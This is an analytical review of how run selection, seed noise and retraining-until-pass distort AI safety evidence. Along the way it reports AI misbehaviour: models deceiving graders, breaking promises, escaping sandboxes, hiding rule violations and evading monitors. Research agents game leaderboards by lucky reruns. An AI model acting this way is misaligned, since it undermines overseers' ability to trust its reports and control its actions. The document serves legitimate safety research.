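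In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code and, as a control, on the same code with an educational framing, then collected 400 answers from each resulting model. After 375 steps, the three control runs gave misaligned answers 6.0, 8.0 and 7.75 percent of the time. These rates were all higher than those of the three insecure-code runs, which were 5.25, 4.25 and 2.25 percent.

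All three control runs scored worse than all three treatment runs. If the two conditions were equal, one or the other would take the three worst places one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the educational framing does harm. The 400 answers also come from only eight questions, which leaves wide, overlapping intervals. Nadaf concludes that the expected order is absent at this scale and "if anything reversed". A more sensitive measurement did find the expected order. The first training update on insecure code shifted the model's probabilities towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the educational version. Someone who ran a single seed of each and saw 5.25 against 6.0 percent could have concluded little from the difference.

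Results can vary with the training data as well as the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. There is also some evidence that results are stable across learning schedules. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. Adjusting the schedule and retraining on the same bad data might therefore not be enough to produce a safe model.

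### One agent in 512

With two or three seeds, researchers can notice that a result varies between runs, but they are unlikely to see a rare outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) could look for rare outcomes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* because their models were tiny and took about 40 minutes each to train. They studied *goal misgeneralization*, in which a program competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

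In one experiment, researchers trained 100 small agents to find a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed. They then replaced the yellow line with a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went to the line and others to the gem, and most were as good at navigating as before. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object shows up in both red and green. An agent could learn to spot the line through either channel and earn the same reward, so the difference between agents appeared only when the objects changed.

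Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels, on a black background. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, using 1,000 mazes per pair. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. Testing noise is very unlikely to explain this preference, because each test used 1,000 mazes.

The rate of 1 in 512 is harder to interpret. The researchers searched a large table of results for anything unusual, and such a search will usually find something that only one agent does. Another agent performed worse than random movement when the lines appeared in only one channel, so the share of agents with some oddity is higher than 1 in 512. The rate for Agent-439's particular preference could be much higher or lower. The agents are also toy programs in a toy maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think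 that large models may have similar outliers, but note that such an experiment would be infeasible on them.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a team trains *n* models with one recipe and none turns out badly, by whatever standard it has set. The recipe may still produce bad runs that the team was lucky enough to avoid. If a share *p* of all runs are bad, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

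$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, none of them bad | Share of bad runs still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A recipe that gives three clean runs could still fail more than half the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 5 percent takes 59 clean runs, which few teams could afford for a large model. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 1 of 512 runs, a team would need more than 1,500 runs.

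The 63 percent bound is a worst case, not an estimate. A reader with other reasons to trust a recipe, such as good results from similar ones, can reasonably expect far fewer bad runs, but the three runs add little to that confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the team reports every run. If a recipe goes wrong half the time, three runs will all be clean only 12.5 percent of the time. But a team that trains ten models will have at least three clean ones to report about 95 percent of the time. Readers who see three clean runs and don't know about the other seven can't use the table.

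The team's tests also have to be able to recognise a bad run. Agent-439, for example, would have passed any test that didn't offer it a gem. And the runs have to repeat every stage that the claim covers. Fifty-nine rounds of safety training on one pretrained model provide little evidence about what would happen with another.

### Selection in both directions

Run selection can make AI seem safer or more dangerous than it is, because a paper about an alignment technique looks better if its published runs are safe, while one about a danger looks better if they misbehave. Researchers could support either paper with the same set of runs by choosing which ones to publish.

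If a recipe goes wrong in one run out of 20, a team that trains three models to show that the recipe is safe has an 86 percent chance of seeing no failures. A team that trains 20 models to show that it is dangerous has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one. Both teams could report their results accurately and still give readers opposite impressions of the recipe.

The published differences between runs are large enough for selective reporting to mislead. In the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, a safeguard that does nothing would appear to cut harmfulness by 9 points if a team used the 0.73 run as its result with the safeguard and the 0.82 run as its result without it. A team warning that harmless data can undo safety training would prefer to report the 0.82 run. With the standard error of 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured, the safest of three independent models would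 on average look 2.9 points safer than the true average for models trained on its dataset, and the least safe would look 2.9 points less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein published both of their seeds for Llama-3.1-70B, but the first alone could have been presented as evidence that models resist emergent misalignment, and the second alone as evidence that they develop it easily.

Selecting test questions has the same effect as selecting runs. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had picked to show interesting behaviour, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Because they reported both figures, readers can see how much the choice of questions mattered.

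These examples show how selection could distort results and in which direction researchers might have an incentive to select. They don't show that any of these groups hid a run. Selection is also a bigger problem for papers that make claims about a technique, which cover every run, than for papers that demonstrate a danger, which need only one bad run.

### What one run of o3 can support

Many important safety findings concern models so expensive that nobody will retrain them to check the results. One example is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The study examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, even when its developers want something else.

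A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of the model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. One copy's documents described the grader as rewarding one thing and the developers as wanting the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed the roles. If the copies behave differently, each leaning toward what it was trained to believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

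They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gets a coding task it can complete only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

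Even from a single run, this is strong evidence that reinforcement learning at a leading company can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it predicts will earn reward. The comparison between checkpoints is also stronger than a comparison between two separate runs would be, because the early and late models share a starting point, a history, and any peculiarities of the run's seed.

The result is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in general has this effect. To measure preferences about coding style, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, 144 in all, and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. The preference for the grader rose clearly on average, though the evidence was mixed on some of the tasks. But all 144 models descend from the same reinforcement learning run, just as all the repeats in a typical unlearning study descend from one trained model.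 Fine-tuning more models would measure the effect of this run more precisely, but it would not show whether other runs have the same effect. By the reasoning behind the zero-failures table, a single run that shows an effect is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with as few as 5 percent of such runs showing it. Højmark and colleagues list this as a limitation, describing the evidence as "ultimately a single run".

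Earlier research had found that checkpoints from this run increasingly reasoned about their graders as training went on. That made it a sensible run to study, but it also means the run was not a random pick from the runs OpenAI might have examined. Højmark and colleagues disclose this history, so readers can allow for it.

Two models other than o3, from different developers, provide some support. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained them with reinforcement learning, and they had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version on one choice of coding style. The shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Both changes were in the same direction as in the o3 run. These results make the general claim more plausible, but because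 the training had rewarded cheating, they don't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result.

The 87 percent comes from a checkpoint without safety training that was further fine-tuned on invented documents, not from the o3 that OpenAI released.

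## Does retraining until a model passes its safety tests weaken the tests?

Developers test a model for safety before they release it. If it fails, they can train it further until it passes, or discard it and train another. Either way, the model they release is sure to pass, because they would otherwise have kept going. The pass is still some evidence of safety if the developer discards models that fail.

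### Discarding failures and training them away

An argument from 2025 uses invented numbers to make the difference precise. Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend, and only 10 percent of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it just as misaligned.

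The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks another idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of them would pass too. The first model to pass therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, five times the chance before testing. Bayes' rule gives the same answer as odds:

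$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

Here 0.9/0.1 compares how often aligned and misaligned models pass, and 0.1/0.9 is the odds of alignment before the test.

Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. Training changes the weights to remove the penalty, and the smallest change that does so may be one that lets the model pass the test while staying misaligned. All 900 misaligned models could then pass along with the 100 aligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall back to 10 percent. The 50 percent figure follows from the example's assumptions, but the 10 percent figure is less certain because it depends on how training would respond to the penalty, which the assumptions don't specify.

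The same thing happens when someone offers a prize for speaking French and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. If the tester stops strangers in the street until one of them can translate it, that person probably speaks French. But if the sentence was on a poster beforehand, the test no longer identifies French speakers, because anyone can look up the translation.

Discarding models is expensive. Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The chance that a passing model is aligned also depends heavily on the quality of the test. If half of misaligned models passed instead of a tenth, that chance would be only 17 percent. If one model in 100 were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, it would be 2 percent.

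Developers have little evidence about how often their tests pass misaligned models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes four exercises in which the company audited models it had deliberately made misaligned. The audits succeeded in the earlier exercises, but the latest one missed a model that put flaws into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file, although the company's monitoring did detect the behaviour. Four exercises with purpose-built models are too few to estimate a rate like the 10 percent in the example.

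A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In that case, 9 of the 90 misaligned models that passed would pass again, along with 81 of the 90 aligned ones. A model that passed both tests would then have a 90 percent chance of being aligned. Whether the mistakes are unrelated depends on why the misaligned models passed. If they were lucky with the questions, new questions of the same kind will expose most of them. But if they can detect tests, more questions of the same kind won't help.

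### Related ideas and guided search

The example treats each attempt as an independent draw from a list of ideas, which critics of the argument found unrealistic. People who come up with training ideas read each other's work and share assumptions about how models learn, so their ideas will tend to succeed or fail together. Discarding failures helps most when some ideas work and others don't. If alignment turns out to be easy, most ideas will work and the test will have few bad models to remove. If it is very hard, almost none will work, and a model that passes will usually be a misaligned one that the test failed to catch.

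Developers also look at which models scored well, change the recipe accordingly, and often aim for the highest score they can get instead of stopping at the first pass. This brings them closer to training against the test, because information from the test reaches the next model, though much more slowly than through a penalty applied at every update. The argument's proponent accepts this but notes that machine learning developers have long used validation scores to guide their work, with much less overfitting than training on the validation data would cause. That record may be too reassuring here, since a language model can recognise a safety test, whereas an image classifier can't recognise its validation images.

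An Anthropic experiment illustrates how guided search can make a detector less effective. The company uses AI monitors to look for reward hacking during training. It took records of reward hacks that the monitors reliably caught and had its Claude Mythos Preview model rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt per record, detection rates fell, but every hack was still caught often enough for the company to rate it a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits over ten rounds and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent of the hacks fell below that threshold.

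Anthropic considers the 50-edit condition unrealistically hostile because it doesn't train its models against these monitors. The experiment also can't separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of seeing the monitor's reasoning. But it shows that a detector can withstand a single attempt to evade it and still fail often against a search guided by the result of each attempt.

Other critics replied that training against a test is sometimes the better choice. In the formula, aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Training against the test might make both equally likely to pass, so that a pass carried no information. The developer would still be no worse off if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10 percent to 50. This could happen if a model's values settle early in training and rewarding honest answers at that stage makes it more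 honest. But the model might instead learn only to look honest. The original example leaves out the favourable case by assuming that the penalty changes only test results.

Failed models also help a developer work out which ideas are bad. A developer that stops using those ideas will do better than one that keeps choosing from the same list. Some critics would therefore use a good test mainly on throwaway runs, to find out which ideas work before training the model that matters.

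### What five failures reveal

If a developer knows that 10 percent of its ideas work, a model that passes on the sixth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first, with a 50 percent chance in both cases. But real developers don't know their success rate, and every failure is evidence that it is low.

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real developer. Suppose we are equally likely to be in an easy world, where 50 percent of runs produce an aligned model, or a hard world, where 1 percent do. The test is the same as before.

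| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Run is aligned and passes | 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.450 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Run is misaligned and passes | 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.050 | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 |
| Run passes | 0.500 | 0.108 |
| Run fails | 0.500 | 0.892 |
| Chance that a passing model is aligned | 90% | 8.3% |

A first pass on attempt *k* means that *k* − 1 models failed before it. Weighting each world by how well it predicts that record gives

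$$P(\text{aligned}) = \frac{0.450 \times 0.5^{\,k-1} + 0.009 \times 0.892^{\,k-1}}{0.500 \times 0.5^{\,k-1} + 0.108 \times 0.892^{\,k-1}}$$

The factor of one half for each world's prior probability cancels. For a pass on the first attempt, this is 0.459 / 0.608, or about 75 percent. For a first pass on the sixth attempt, it is

$$\frac{0.0141 + 0.0051}{0.0156 + 0.0610} \approx 0.25$$

| First pass on attempt | Chance that the model is aligned |
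|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |

The chance of five failures in a row is 56 percent in the hard world but only 3 percent in the easy one. A developer whose sixth model passes is therefore probably in the hard world, where most passing models are misaligned. A random run had a 25.5 percent chance of being aligned before any testing, and a model that passes on the sixth attempt has roughly the same chance.

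Outsiders who don't know that the model took six attempts will reach a different answer. If they know that the developer would have kept going until some model passed, the pass gives them no information about which world they are in, and their estimate of the chance of alignment is the average of 90 and 8.3 percent, or 49 percent. If they assume that the developer trained only one model, they will put it at 75 percent.

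This calculation assumes that only the random draw changes between attempts. If the developer repairs its recipe after each failure, the sixth recipe may be much better than the first, and the early failures are weaker evidence about it. The developer may also have learned how to get a model through the test without making it safer. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how many attempts there were and what changed between them.

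### The dispute over Claude 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document describing the models and their safety tests, reports tests on multiple checkpoints during training. For dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, the company gave its decision-makers the highest score that any checkpoint had reached. This is also selection, but it errs on the side of caution because it makes a model look more dangerous than a typical checkpoint.

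The published results come from the final models unless the card states otherwise. Anthropic also says in the chapter on harmful requests that its experts passed test findings to the fine-tuning team, which used them to improve later versions.

According to one critic, this process has an unstated stopping rule, which is that the company keeps testing and adjusting the model until it passes enough tests, then releases it. A bad model could pass under this rule if it detected that it was being tested and behaved well until release, or if it had learned to behave well in the situations the tests cover but misbehave in others. The critic suggested that the released model could be the first "lucky roll", a version that happened to pass but shared the other versions' tendency to fail similar tests.

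Several people who had worked on the assessment replied, and one accepted the description for routine behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, but not for subtler kinds of misalignment. They said the testers had adapted their methods to what they found instead of relying on fixed questions, and the company had not iterated very hard against the assessment for this release. They conceded that adaptive testing only postpones the problem, since a team could also keep retraining until its best testers found nothing.

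Another argument was that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development, and the company had tested early checkpoints as well as similar past models. The team had also given less weight to tests whose results it had already used in training, but it had not reserved any tests for the end.

They added that the assessment was never meant to be a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to release. They argued for release because they thought the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Some readers found this unsatisfying, because a company that expected to build far more capable models soon would soon need a better procedure.

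The point about earlier checkpoints answers the worry about deception better than the worry about luck. A model that misbehaves openly halfway through training is probably not skilled at hiding its misbehavior. But if later versions pass only after earlier ones fail, those failures count against the final model much as the five failed runs do in the two-worlds example. They count for less than five separate runs would, because checkpoints from one run share most of their training and the team may have fixed real faults between them. Results on tests that had never influenced the training would have been the best evidence that the model didn't pass by luck.

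### Keeping the tests out of training

In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls this problem *Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The company uses the term for a model that does well on an evaluation in a narrow way that doesn't carry over to comparable situations. This can happen when developers train on the evaluation or repeatedly adjust the training in response to the results.

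The company's safeguard resembles the way machine learning researchers divide their data. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, the company's researchers build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to compare possible fixes. They take the training data for the fix from a different source. They don't use the audits and monitors while developing the fix, so these can still serve as an independent check.

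During early internal use, Mythos Preview behaved recklessly, for example by giving itself permissions it was not supposed to have. Anthropic added training environments that provoke and penalise this behaviour. It deliberately made them unlike the evaluations and did not check them against any evaluation while building them. The environments gave no reward for completing the task, because such a reward might have taught the model to do the same things covertly. Anthropic did not try to address another known problem, unprompted whistleblowing, because it had not studied the causes closely enough to choose a principled fix.

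These precautions make it harder for a model to learn the answers to an audit, but they don't eliminate selection. The audits still influence whether the company trains the model further, and further training gives the model another chance to pass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company adjusted the training "at several points" in response to reckless behaviour. Readers would need to know how many times it did this, and what each round involved, to judge how much selection took place.

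The card gives more detail on earlier versions, which accounted for nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents Anthropic observed during internal use. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and contact a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In rare cases, earlier versions broke a rule and then tried to hide what they had done.

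The company found no clear cover-ups by the final version. But its monitoring had detected them in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, so a clean record is convincing only after heavy use. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean transcripts, by the same formula that requires 59 clean runs to rule out a 5 percent failure rate.

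A model can also pass its tests and then misbehave without any retraining in between. Anthropic held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview from wide internal use for 24 hours while it ran roughly a dozen kinds of assessment. These found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the company then allowed that use. The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, in long working sessions that the assessments had not imitated well.

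In September 2026, Anthropic described a similar failure in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models, including an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no solution within its permitted scope. In the terms of the 2025 argument, blind spots like these raise the share of misaligned models that pass, so discarding the models that fail achieves less.

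### When the reward code can see the reasoning

A developer can also turn a test into a training target by accident. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on what the reasoning contains, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence therefore try to hide it from the program that calculates the reward.

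In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. An episode is one attempt at a training task. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

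The company is uncertain how much this changed the model's reasoning. In one evaluation, the model had to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. When models reasoned at length, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The accidental training may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

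Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident like it. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

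Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the 8 percent error. The chance that none of the 100 samples would contain the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 percent. The same check would have missed the smaller error about 99 percent of the time.

Accidents may not be the main way training shapes the reasoning. Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this is mostly because Claude sometimes reasons in its visible answer. The reward does cover that answer, and habits Claude learns there could spread to its private reasoning. If so, a developer could fix every software error and still weaken this test. Redwood Research credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and notes that those models describe their plans to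 misbehave quite openly.

### The three days Anthropic discarded

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, changed the training environments and continued training.

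A rollback like this discards a bad version and changes the training in response to what that version did. Whether it weakens later tests depends on the change. If training rewards empty disclaimers, correcting the reward removes the incentive to write them. Penalising any mention of a reviewer would be riskier, because the model could stop mentioning reviewers and still write to impress them. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking a developer can see may favour reward hacking it can't see. Anthropic says it changed the environments so that the model would not relearn the behaviour, but doesn't describe the changes.

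There is some evidence that faulty training environments cause misbehaviour and are worth repairing. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated computer, attacked other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training misbehaved less. In April, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' earlier warnings as false alarms.

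The absence of notes to a reviewer after the rollback would not prove that the underlying tendency was gone. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention this. Tests built separately from the training environments are better evidence. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the final model cheated less often than earlier Claude models, whether or not the instructions prohibited cheating.

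The April documents discuss reward hacking during training, but their main passages on it do not mention the rollback, which discarded three days of training. In the system card's section on monitoring during training, Anthropic reports that in about 0.01 percent of episodes the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. The risk update's section on Goodharting covers the exposed reasoning and the environments added after internal use. Anthropic removed some material from the public version of the risk update to protect its intellectual property, so the full version may mention the rollback.

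The omission matters less for judging the released model than for learning how often this kind of training produces a model that writes for its grader. People interested in that question learned about a clear failure more than six months after the company noticed it, and they still can't tell from one disclosed rollback how many there were in total.

OpenAI has made related disclosures in its account of the GPT-4o update and its study of o3 checkpoints, and Google DeepMind has reported how it chose among seeds for its Gemini probes. Training 100 candidates is practical for a small classifier, but developers usually run the final tests of a large language model on a model they have been adjusting all along.

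## How common is unreported selection of runs?

Nobody knows how often researchers leave runs out of a paper because of how they turned out. Readers can't tell from the text that a run was discarded, and the sycophancy paper would read the same if the team had trained only three models. Counting such cases would require the teams' records or admissions.

Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* describes eight such practices, one of which is cherry-picking training runs, datasets, measures or competing methods to make a new method look best. Trosten checked papers from a leading computer vision conference for six of the eight, but not for cherry-picking, because it is hard to detect from a publication.

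Readers also can't detect unreported selection from the published numbers, because a suspiciously small spread, such as 12, 15 and 18 percent, could also come from an unusually steady recipe.

### Golden seeds and weak rivals

A 2024 catalogue lists 44 practices that can make a model's reported performance misleading or hard to check. One, the "golden seed", is training or tuning with many seeds, which lets a team keep the luckiest one. The compilers believe nobody does this by accident. They say the same about publishing a score from a single run without error bars, and about the "file drawer", where researchers leave negative results unpublished.

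The label is too strict for golden seeds, because ordinary trial and error can amount to the unintended seed search that Picard described. A team that worked this way could truthfully say, if asked, that it had not picked its seed.

Several entries concern the methods a new technique is compared with. A team can tune these rivals less thoroughly than its own method, perhaps by oversight, or it can deliberately choose weak ones. It can also keep removing parts of a benchmark until its method wins. Another entry, "whack-a-mole", means watching for specific failures and fine-tuning them away one at a time. Safety teams do something close to this whenever they retrain a model after a failed test.

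The catalogue shows how a result could mislead, but it doesn't estimate how common any of these practices are. Its compilers say they haven't measured this.

### How many papers report several seeds

Reviewers can at least count the papers that report more than one run. Trosten examined ten papers from 2016 to 2020. Five were the most cited at the conference, and five were drawn at random from its 200 most cited. None reported a measure of uncertainty or a significance test. One reader's assessment of ten papers can't establish a rate, but these were some of the most influential papers in the field.

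Other small surveys found similar results. *Run, Forest, Run?* (2020) covers research that uses machine learning to predict properties of software, such as where the bugs are. Only 4 of 45 papers had rerun their models with different seeds, and 29 didn't report the values of their settings. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) builds on earlier papers that claimed one language model beat another by margins such as 0.008 and 0.0173. None of those papers reported what happened when the seed changed.

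*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) reviews how 85 language-processing articles published between 2015 and 2021 used seeds. It classes the use in 48 articles as risky. Of these, 24 relied on a single fixed seed, and 24 compared distributions of scores generated by varying only the seed. The practice showed no clear improvement over the period. The 85 articles came from a search for work that discusses seeds, so they can't be used to estimate how many language-processing papers never mention them.

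A paper may report the spread of its results without the number of runs. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract results from 885 papers about learning from networks, such as molecules or citation links. When the number of runs behind a result was unavailable, Ritzert assumed four, taking that as the minimum for a paper to report a standard deviation.

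The broadest survey, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), covered 56,800 papers from five major AI conferences but did not measure unreported selection of runs. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. The survey also tracked pseudocode, data splits, hardware, software and experimental set-up, but not the number of seeds or excluded runs, so a paper could meet all seven criteria and still omit seven out of ten runs.

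A team that reports a single run may have trained only one model, so reporting one run doesn't prove selection. A paper that reports a standard deviation includes several runs but may still leave others out. These surveys therefore measure how much researchers disclose about their runs, not how often they select among them.

### Ten alignment papers

No one appears to have published a count of how many alignment papers report several seeds or explain excluded runs. The closest is a pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which checked ten papers for five features. Four were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about safety testing, two about the inner workings of models and one about robustness.

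None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one met the standard for complete reporting, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Navaie judged all the papers alone. The intervals are also wide, so up to 28 percent of alignment papers could have independent verification, and between 2 and 40 percent could have complete reporting. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two readers, is under way.

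The completeness score is a yes-or-no judgement, so it doesn't measure how many runs a paper left out. The absence of outside verification means that any selection would probably have gone unnoticed, but it doesn't imply that anyone selected runs.

### Results that shrink on a second attempt

Repeating published work could reveal selection indirectly. If papers reported typical runs, repeats with fresh seeds would do better than the original about as often as worse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, cites a 2021 study of language-processing research in which repeats under the same conditions did worse more often than better. Selection would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if replicators know the method less well than its inventors.

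Their own replication study shows that ordinary replications reveal little about selection. They tried to replicate 22 of 30 highly cited AI papers, working at most 40 hours on each, and reproduced six fully and five partly. They had at least partial success with six of the seven papers for which code and data were available, and with five of the 15 for which only data was. For five of the 11 papers they couldn't reproduce, they got no result at all, usually because they ran out of time, which isn't evidence against the original findings. A successful replication may also simply repeat a lucky run if the shared code includes the seed that the original team chose.

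Unequal comparisons are easier to detect, because the rival method's score often appears elsewhere. Ritzert found that 67.1 percent of the graph-learning papers included at least one result significantly worse than a score already published for the same method. In 38.5 percent of such cases, the better score would have closed at least half the gap between that method and the best known result. Some of these discrepancies are innocent, because the best published score for any method is partly luck and a fair rerun will often fall short of it. Ritzert also didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, and the automated system may have matched results from different test conditions.

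*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 papers on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of these papers, 93 percent claimed that machine learning beat traditional methods. The reviewers judged that 79 percent of those claims relied on weak baselines, and concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses.

AI safety researchers have debated on a forum whether their field has this problem. One wrote that several well-received safety papers were hard to replicate, and that one popular paper was mostly false because its statistics depended on a very specific way of running the test. The same researcher estimated that a small team could check most important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. Another agreed that many safety papers don't replicate well, but added that many replicate partly, and that whether this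 is a problem depends on what the paper claimed.

The original poster declined to name the failed papers when asked. This seriously weakens the claim, because nobody else can check it and the criticised researchers can't respond. Another participant had set up the code from many safety papers and seen no particular pattern of failure. The complaint was also about the choice of test rather than runs, so even if it is correct, it is little evidence about seed selection. Several people offered money towards replications, one of them at least $100,000, which suggests that some informed readers find the worry plausible.

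### An experiment that logged every attempt

When AI agents do the research, software can record everything they try. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours.

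An agent chose a training method and wrote a plan, which the system froze before any results came in. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the model on several safety benchmarks and posted the result to a leaderboard that all five agents could read. An agent could therefore get another chance at a high score with very little compute.

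Another monitor later checked the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It was instructed to count reporting the best of many seeds or test runs as cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record in full. The study confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise in the scoring would improve its result. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that reviewed plans. Some cases fell into more than one group.

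Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and Chen and colleagues didn't use it as a reported result.

The reruns make up 1.6 percent of all methods, but a research project usually tries many methods. At that rate, a search through 150 methods would include two or three reruns. The share of projects with at least one rerun could therefore be far higher than 1.6 percent.

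The searching that the agents were allowed to do probably inflated the reported scores more than their cheating did. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues say that the highest of so many noisy scores is biased upwards. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the winner's score would have been too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise, using the calculation for the best of several runs. The methods differed in quality, so the actual inflation was smaller.

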